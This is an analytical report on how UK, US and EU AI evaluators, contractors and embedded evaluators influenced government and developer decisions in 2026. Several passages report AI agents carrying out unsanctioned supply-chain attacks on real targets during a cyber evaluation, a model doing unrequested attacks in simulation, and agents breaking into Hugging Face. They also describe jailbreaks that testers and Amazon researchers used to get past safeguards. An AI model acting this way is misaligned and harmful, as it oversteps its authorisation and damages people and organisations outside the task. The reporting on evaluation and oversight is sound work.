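A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the part on weapons of mass destruction. One member, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio (2026), says it will adapt its existing virology test, build new ones and compare AI models' scores with experts'. The consultancy Technopolis Group leads the sociotechnical part, which began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. Technopolis had earlier helped the Office prepare the code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

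This design should make the Office more likely to use the findings, because it asked for them and they will arrive on a template that its staff already use. The Office also couldn't disown a contractor as easily as the State Department did. If it orders a developer to restrict a model because of a contractor's test, it will have to defend that test as its own. These are predictions, since the contractors' announcements describe only planned tests, and it is unclear what the contractors have delivered since.

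The same few organisations work for both governments and AI developers. SecureBio previously had a contract with CAISI, and it reviews models for Anthropic. A regulator that needs rare expertise may have to hire people who also depend on a developer's goodwill.

The UK's science department, DSIT, awarded Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, a £720,000 contract to deliver the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report, according to Stotles' *International Resource*, a procurement listing. The main task was to find and recruit the experts. A DSIT notice (2025) also describes a commissioned review of UK AISI's risk assessment methods. Paying an outsider to check the government's own evaluator could make the evaluator's findings more credible to other departments, especially if DSIT publishes any criticism.

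### CAISI's agreements and the missing web page

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, partners since 2024, also had updated agreements. According to NIST, the new agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. CAISI had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, so the administration has some say in which questions CAISI asks.

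NIST didn't include the agreements' text in its announcement or say whether developers see drafts, whether they can block publication, or how much notice they must give before leaving. The agreements are voluntary, so a developer can presumably stop cooperating whenever it likes.

Even the announcement soon disappeared from the government's website. On 11 May, Rozen (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that the link to it led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. A source told Axios that CAISI's staff were told to take the page down and given no explanation (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). The White House and the Commerce Department declined to comment on the record about the removal or whether the programme was continuing.

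A dispute over who should test AI models may explain it. Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku reported in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* that the administration was split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role. A page advertising Commerce's own programme could have annoyed the plan's supporters. President Trump was also about to visit Beijing, and officials may have wanted no AI announcements before the trip. Nobody has confirmed either explanation.

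After the removal, two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models. The government apparently kept its access, although outsiders no longer had the official description of the arrangement.

Commerce officials argued for keeping the work civilian because they thought companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and other countries would distrust the results, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. This is plausible, since a company with foreign customers may not want a spy agency studying its product, but the claim came from one side in a bureaucratic fight. The June executive order gave the NSA a leading role anyway, so outsiders could check the claim if the government disclosed which developers had volunteered since then.

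### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. With that access, evaluators could watch a model's training and question the people who built it, which they can't do by testing a finished model.

Publication quickly became a point of dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*) that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have softened. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI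 said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

A week later Anthropic announced terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, as part of a three-tier system described in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms at length. The arrangements differ a good deal:

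| Evaluator and host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic (lowest tier) | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Middle tier at Anthropic | More information | Needs no approval |
| METR at Anthropic (highest tier) | Six people with laptops, office space and internal tools | Anthropic can't veto it but can require redactions in defined categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |

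METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. As with the duty to answer the NTSB's recommendations, the company can still refuse, but readers will know that it did. However, Anthropic doesn't share details of its models' architecture, customers' data or legally privileged material with METR. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies treat as trade secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

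Apollo can publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule should keep rumours out of the reports, but it also makes evaluators depend on staff being willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

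Thezvi welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives each evaluator the resources it considers necessary for that assessment, which isn't the same as giving them an employee's access.

Financial ties between evaluators and the companies they assess are another problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

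Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank can't remove them. AI developers can limit evaluators' access or do without their evaluations, as the Associated Press points out in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Apollo's pilot lasts only four months, and OpenAI could choose not to renew it.

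So far this objection is mostly about what companies could do. Reuters' account shows that they wanted control over publication, but not that they used it to suppress a finding. There is also some evidence against the objection. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published an unflattering account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI couldn't have kept it quiet.

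Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press article what role government testing would still have if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government body can give a minister or a security agency the dangerous details that an embedded evaluator must leave out of a public report.

### What the terms do to uptake

There is little evidence that an office that pays for an assessment will be ready to use it. The 30 American cities in the nudge experiments ran the trials themselves but adopted only 27% of the tested changes. The State Department had a specific decision to make but never publicly connected Gladstone's report with it. The AI Office may do better because it has powers to use, but it has barely begun.

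The Gladstone case shows that a government can disown a contractor with almost no consequences. Its own evaluators are harder to disown, so officials who dislike their findings have more reason to delay or withhold them, as the Commerce Department allegedly did with the R1 results.

There is better evidence that developer agreements give evaluators access to models than that they limit what others learn from the tests. CAISI has tested unreleased models, which no contractor could have done without the developer's permission. Its published assessments in 2025 and 2026 concentrated on Chinese models, while most of its work on unreleased American ones stayed private. Restrictive terms could explain that pattern, but so could an administration that was more interested in publicising the weaknesses of Chinese models.

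According to NIST, CAISI also has a memorandum with the General Services Administration to support evaluations when the government buys AI for USAi, its shared platform for federal agencies. In principle, this combines the advantages of both arrangements, because the buyer wants the result before a particular decision and a developer that wants the sale has a reason to grant access.

Better terms could also have fixed part of what went wrong with Gladstone. The State Department could have promised in the contract to publish its decision on whether to monitor AI, with its reasons, within 90 days of receiving the report. The bureau could still have rejected everything Gladstone proposed, but people outside the department would have known what it decided.

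## How much influence has the UK institute had, and why?

UK AISI has helped AI companies find weaknesses in their models, and in November 2026 the Prime Minister quoted its warnings to Parliament. Government decisions that its tests changed are much harder to find. The institute can't make a developer hand over a model, and in September 2026 the White House asked two American companies to stop giving it new models until US agencies had reviewed them.

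### From a taskforce to an institute

The institute began in June 2023 as a taskforce whose chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. By the institute's own account, it recruited an advisory board of national-security and machine-learning experts in its first 11 weeks. In November Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute, inside the science department, and by February 2024 it was testing models before their release.

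Its staff now formally answer to the technology secretary, but the institute kept a link to Downing Street. Hogarth stayed on as chair. In June 2026, the month before Andy Burnham became Prime Minister, the AI Security Institute listed Jade Leung as both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. The adviser role gave her direct access, but it also meant that she helped produce the findings and then advised on what to do about them, a position that worried Sherman Kent.

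The institute also has close ties to the intelligence services. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Henry de Zoete had replaced him by September 2026. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, have jointly published advice on how defenders can use AI.

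UK AISI also has much more funding than CAISI. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press, in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, put it at about eight times. The estimates differ mostly because Transformer counted half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, on top of the $10 million CAISI gets from Congress each year. UK AISI also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, which matters because testing an agent properly can take a lot of computing power.

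### The Mythos Preview evaluation

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it didn't release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report in The Indian Express. The institute published its results six days after the announcement.

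The results below come from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which used two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag tasks, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. These tasks test single skills, so the institute also used simulated networks in which the model has to link dozens of steps. One of these tests was "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network that the institute later used on Kimi K3.

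| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag tasks | 73% solved | No model could solve any before April 2025 |
| "The Last Ones", attempts finished | 3 of 10 | No earlier model had finished |
| "The Last Ones", average steps | 22 of 32 | 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best |
| "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial site | Not finished | |

The three complete attacks drew the most attention, but they came from only ten attempts, so the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps completed is probably the better measure of progress, since it uses all ten attempts. The model's failure on "Cooling Tower" shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to cross first. The model was also still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could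 process, so an attacker who could pay for more might do better.

The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had got it inside. It later reached the same limited conclusion about K3.

Security experts widely cited the findings, according to The Indian Express, and at least one law firm, Stephenson Harwood, explained them to businesses. Its *That Mythos moment* presents UK AISI as a check on whether Anthropic's model really was a step change, which is useful when the only other source is the company that built it. These responses are decent evidence of conceptual use outside government.

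It is unclear how far the evaluation changed what British ministers, financial regulators or MPs did that spring. Anthropic's announcement alone gave them good reason to act. A regulator who hears that a company considers its own model too dangerous to release can start asking banks how fast they install security updates, without waiting for a test. The dates don't settle the question either. The published report can't have prompted anything officials did before 13 April, but some of them may have had the results earlier, through the NCSC or Leung.

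The best evidence of the institute's influence would be a decision that depended on the details of its evaluation. Anthropic's warning was enough to justify a general alert, but guidance focused on small organisations without active monitoring would fit the institute's findings much better, because that is where its tests showed a danger. The institute's own advice doesn't help to separate its influence from that of Anthropic's warning, because organisations should have been following such advice anyway. The institute recommended installing updates, controlling access and keeping logs, and referred organisations to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme, which covers common threats whether or not the attackers use AI.

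The institute correctly expected other models to catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished one of the institute's two simulations by early May, and a newer version of Mythos then completed both, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In July, Kimi K3, which anyone can now download, also finished "The Last Ones". An official who read the April report and began planning for attacks by cheap, widely available models would have had about three months to prepare before Kimi K3's result.

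By late November the NCSC was telling Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and the Bank of England had warned of risks from advanced AI models. Both warnings are consistent with the institute's findings, but also with the many real attacks that had occurred by then.

### Agents that attacked real targets

One of those attacks came from the institute's own tests. In August 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine cyber evaluation. A follow-up in October identified the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the action as a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

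On 28 September the institute published a related test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this time entirely in simulation. Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The clearest effect was on the institute itself, which changed the security of its testing and described the changes on 1 October. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave the government's response in a speech on 12 October. He said the culture department, the NCSC and UK AISI would work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He also said ministers would consider changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already in the House of Lords, to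 cover serious AI incidents and near misses.

These plans closely match the subject of the institute's reports. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic's models had breached several organisations, and in September Australia's prime minister had disclosed that an OpenAI model had got into files on a government website. Even a minister who had never opened UK AISI's reports would have been under pressure to announce something similar. The institute probably helped officials understand the problem through its reports and provided staff who had dealt with an incident, but there is no sign that the reports changed a decision on their own.

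It was also unclear how much ministers had decided. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, said in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She said that even incident reporting might apply only to the victims. That would be a serious gap, because the operator of a hospital network may never learn that an AI agent was responsible for an attack, while the developer or evaluator running the agent can check its logs.

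### The letter to Burnham

The strongest case for the institute's influence on a senior politician rests on a letter and some conversations, not on any single evaluation. On 29 November de Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about AI that helps build its successors. Downing Street published the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* the next day, and Burnham quoted it that afternoon to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister.

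The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. They also told Burnham that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Much of the letter's evidence came from the developers. Inc. Russia's long summary of the letter mentions Anthropic's estimate that Claude did most of the work on 26% of its research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was supervising AI agents that did almost six days' work each day. The directors acknowledged that such figures were the companies' own estimates, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress. Anthropic had already published its figure in September. If the letter persuaded Burnham,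 it was because people he trusted had put the evidence together for him.

According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the Prime Minister announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control. He also announced that the institute would publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

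Some of the announcement can't have resulted from the letter. The recent Budget had already put another £500 million into testing AI, improving cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham had promoted the institute at the United Nations in September and called for a single set of global principles, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. He had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks on 28 November, the day before the letter's date. But he was also talking to the institute around then, so the letter may have recorded advice he had already heard.

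There was also a cyberattack in the week before Burnham spoke. It forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. An attack on a department that millions of people rely on would have put AI on any prime minister's agenda.

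This case is better than most because there is some evidence of what Burnham thought beforehand. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's judgement that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. Tom Ough, writing for UnHerd, credited both the attack and the letter with changing his mind. I think this is about right. The attack probably explains why he acted that week, but by itself it suggested only a need for better cyber defences, so the institute probably explains why he spoke about AI systems building themselves. The NTSB's long campaign for automatic train braking may have worked in a similar way.

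Burnham still announced no duty on developers to submit their models. He asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help.

### What developers changed

It is simpler to argue that the institute influences developers, because they can act on its findings without going through a cabinet committee. A New York Times reporter watched four of the institute's experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest model. The team's leader, Xander Davies, said the companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back.

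Outsiders can confirm parts of this from OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, which credit the institute. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the science department's annual report counts dozens of vulnerabilities found before release. Davies' own account of the fixes is weaker evidence. We also can't tell from a count of vulnerabilities how many a company's own testers would have found soon afterwards.

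The institute's testers have also needed longer to find a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any forbidden request. The time rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The testers were presumably getting better too, so safeguards may have improved more than these times suggest. But developers had their own reasons to improve them, including bad press and customer complaints, and the institute still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

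The government claims a larger influence in UK AISI's factsheet on its 2025 trends report, where it says the findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions". Persuading a company to delay a launch would matter far more than getting it to block one jailbreak, but the factsheet gives no example of a company that changed a launch.

Other evaluators have also adopted the institute's methods. Several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, its free software for running tests. This influence is easy to overlook, because a government may receive results produced with Inspect without ever reading a British report.

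### Access that others can withdraw

This work on unreleased models depends on companies choosing to share them. In September 2026, de Zoete told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute its newest model, Mythos 5.1, because no organisation outside the United States had access to it. He added that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined twice within a month to submit a model.

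On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems first. That is a reasonable aim, but the institute is much less useful if it sees a model too late for the developer to fix anything.

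The institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and credited conversations with the US government. Asked whether the access would last, he said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

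Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute depends too heavily on developers' goodwill and can no longer take early access for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't require access, such as setting standards for British firms that test AI and researching ways to verify what AI agents have done. I think they are right about the risk, but September's events also show that goodwill isn't enough to secure access, because OpenAI and Anthropic could have wanted British testing and still have followed a request from their own government.

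Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would force developers to cooperate if they wanted British customers. But such a law wouldn't give the institute the first look at an American model, and a developer could respond by launching in Britain later. The institute might also learn less in practice. It says its collaborations give it a privileged view of how companies develop their models, and engineers may talk less freely to a body that can punish their employer.

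The government had listed no bill on frontier AI by September. Parliament's human rights committee called for one that month, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described Sobel's bill as unlikely to get far without government support. Ministers had three years of the institute's findings to justify a law if they wanted one, so a lack of evidence probably did not hold them back.

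### Why it has had this much influence

Money matters, since it pays for simulations that take months to build. Talent is a weaker explanation for the institute's advantage over its American counterpart, CAISI. Transformer says CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but considers UK AISI more influential across its own government.

Early access made the Mythos Preview evaluation possible, and quick publication let people outside government use it. Neither was enough to make ministers act. The institute had been publishing evidence of faster AI progress in hacking for a year before Burnham's speech. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months.

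Personal links better explain how the warnings reached Downing Street. They have also lasted longer than links to a single patron usually do. A Conservative prime minister created the institute, and two Labour ones have kept it. OTA also had friends in both parties, but UK AISI has further protection because successive governments have needed it for their foreign policy. Britain has no leading AI developer of its own, but the institute gives the prime minister something to offer other countries.

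That also makes ministers' praise weaker evidence of influence. Burnham can promote the institute abroad because it raises Britain's standing, whether or not he intends to act on its findings. It would be better evidence if a minister accepted a setback because of a finding, such as delaying a government contract with a developer whose model had failed a safeguard test.

The institute may soon find it harder to produce results that ministers can use. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports the institute's announcement on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved "Zero Energy", its hardest simulated attack. Its staff had spent five months building the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. The institute said the results should be read "as a floor, not a ceiling". Once the best models all finish a test, ministers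 can no longer use it to tell which of them is more dangerous, or by how much.

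## What part has the US centre played in major decisions?

CAISI, the British institute's American counterpart, probably had little to do with the US government's decision in June 2026 to force Anthropic's most powerful models off the market. Its tests seem to have mattered more in the following weeks, as officials decided what the company had to fix before the models could return. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources in news reports, and the centre published nothing about the case.

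### Names, directors and money

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Biden administration announces the US AI Safety Institute |
| June 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renames it CAISI |
| April 2026 | The White House removes a new director, Collin Burns, after four days; Chris Fall replaces him |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commerce Department confirms that Fall is resigning |
| By 12 October 2026 | The centre becomes CAISSI |
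| 8 November 2026 | The Associated Press reports that it still has no permanent director |

The second renaming followed President Trump's decision in September 2026 to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence". NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September.

Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic. The White House asked him to resign once it realised this, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk summarises. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. A former employee of a company that the centre tests does have a conflict of interest, but the White House could have found out about his previous job before he started.

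Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, led the centre for three months. A Commerce official said in Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* that his appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by November. The centre's testers kept working through these changes, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out three days after the department confirmed Fall's departure.

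Sources put the centre's budget at about $10 million or about $15 million, depending on whether they include half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. Congress provided $10 million in fiscal 2026 and in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The larger figure is a better guide to what the centre can spend this year, but the centre can't count on the loan money continuing. Both figures are below the $21.3 million that the Office of Technology Assessment had in its last year, even before adjusting for three decades of inflation.

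### How the government took Mythos and Fable offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had heavy safeguards so that anyone could use it. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Two days later, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Jassy first mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else. He also told Bessent he was worried about every leading developer's models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

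Events then moved very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source |
| 12 June, after 5 p.m. | Lutnick's letter imposes export controls |
| 12 June, by 10 p.m. | Anthropic has shut off both models for everyone |
| 14–16 June | Anthropic's engineers meet officials in Washington, without reaching a deal |
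| 26 June | Lutnick allows approved organisations to use Mythos again |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable returns to the public |

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use the models. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

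Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), an unnamed US official said that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the letter would take the models offline, Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

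Some officials had wanted controls before Amazon found anything. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it first threatened controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off the customer, a global telecoms firm, without any such threat. The NSA was also pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan.

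### Did CAISI's tests lead to the controls?

Officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, relaying Politico, names seven people who took part for the government: Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, three White House aides and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls. None of them worked for CAISI. Herrera and Nolan's reconstruction, based on conversations with more than half a dozen people involved, doesn't mention the centre either.

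Transformer judged that CAISI's tests had little influence, and adds that Fall was briefed on the model's abilities. It also reports, without giving a source, that CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before the shutdown.

Kessler, the only official to discuss the question on the record, gave CAISI a larger part. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that he told a House committee the controls were based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on "a phone call". Asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said the assessment function was elsewhere in Commerce and pointed to CAISI.

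His testimony deserves some weight because he gave it under his own name to a committee that oversees his bureau. But S&P Global's account doesn't include any explanation from him of what CAISI had found, when it had tested or whether anyone had waited for the result. He also had an obvious reason to make the decision sound technical, since Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, had just asked him about Jassy's call.

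The timing of the test matters a good deal. If CAISI tested Fable before its release, the result can't have been decisive. A reassuring one didn't protect the model, and a worrying one didn't lead anyone to act until Amazon called. (Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the launch. A source close to the company had earlier said only that the government did not object.)

If CAISI tested the jailbreak on 11 or 12 June, its finding could have had more effect. Officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings raised national-security concerns, according to a Politico report relayed by IAPP. A government test might have supplied that proof. The unnamed official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the issue needed attention. A good team with Amazon's report could probably repeat the jailbreak within a day.

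But the two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak meant, so repeating it wouldn't have settled the argument. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask.

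An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national-security threats because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. On that view, a jailbreak is dangerous because of the strength of the model, even if its first results are harmless. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows only what the jailbreak had exposed so far, so it doesn't address what a more determined attacker might get from it.

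CAISI had the skills to investigate both claims by running Amazon's prompts on several companies' models and then trying to push the jailbreak further on Fable. If it did this before the ultimatum, officials kept the result from Anthropic, whose source said they gave no details of the threat.

### What Anthropic had to fix

CAISI's influence is easier to see after the models went offline. On Monday 15 June, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. The company wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem, according to the unnamed official who spoke to Axios. CAISI and the NSA said Anthropic's changes weren't good enough, and the company made more.

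This is the best evidence that a finding by the centre directly changed something, which is what instrumental use requires. But it comes from one anonymous official who had reason to present the government as rigorous, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have made the extra changes if only the NSA had objected.

Anthropic confirms that it worked closely with the government on a fix. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also makes Fable refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

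The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If CAISI thought highly of even the original safeguards, it is odd that it rejected the first improvements to them. Perhaps it admired the system as a whole but still wanted one weakness fixed. CAISI could have cleared this up by publishing a page of test results, but officials had told it to stop publishing just before the controls began. The only account of its verdict from a named source therefore came from the company it had tested.

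CAISI also had much more leverage than usual because Lutnick's letter backed its objections. A developer can normally ignore them or put them off until the next version, but this time Anthropic couldn't offer Fable to the public until Lutnick changed his mind. The company was also preparing to list its shares (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), so an open quarrel with the government would have hurt it.

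That leverage may last. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. A developer that remembers what happened to Fable will probably take CAISI's requests more seriously, even though the agreement it signed is still voluntary.

But technical approval doesn't fully explain why Lutnick lifted the controls. Transformer reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Ryan Baasch, of the White House's National Economic Council, pushed for terms friendlier to industry. There was also outside pressure. A legal researcher told Herrera and Nolan that the June letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick from Rep.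 Liccardo's office, questioned what the controls meant for the rest of the industry.

Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that, on 29 June, the Pentagon and the NSA had still not approved Fable's return. Lutnick withdrew the controls the next day. The unnamed official said that agency heads had gradually approved Anthropic's changes, so the last of them may have agreed in time. Alternatively, the politicians may have stopped waiting for them.

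In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation by Kessler's bureau of "diversion risks", the risks that a controlled product ends up with someone who shouldn't have it. The bureau may have relied on CAISI's tests to judge how much harm such a person could do, since Kessler later described assessment as CAISI's job. If so, the centre's work affected the decision, but outsiders couldn't easily tell because it appeared under another office's name.

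### GPT-5.6

The government handled OpenAI's next model more quietly. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos, OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had individually approved (The Next Web, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the limited release as a response to a government request. OpenAI complained that such reviews weren't sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The company was still holding daily technical discussions with officials in early July, and the administration later approved the model.

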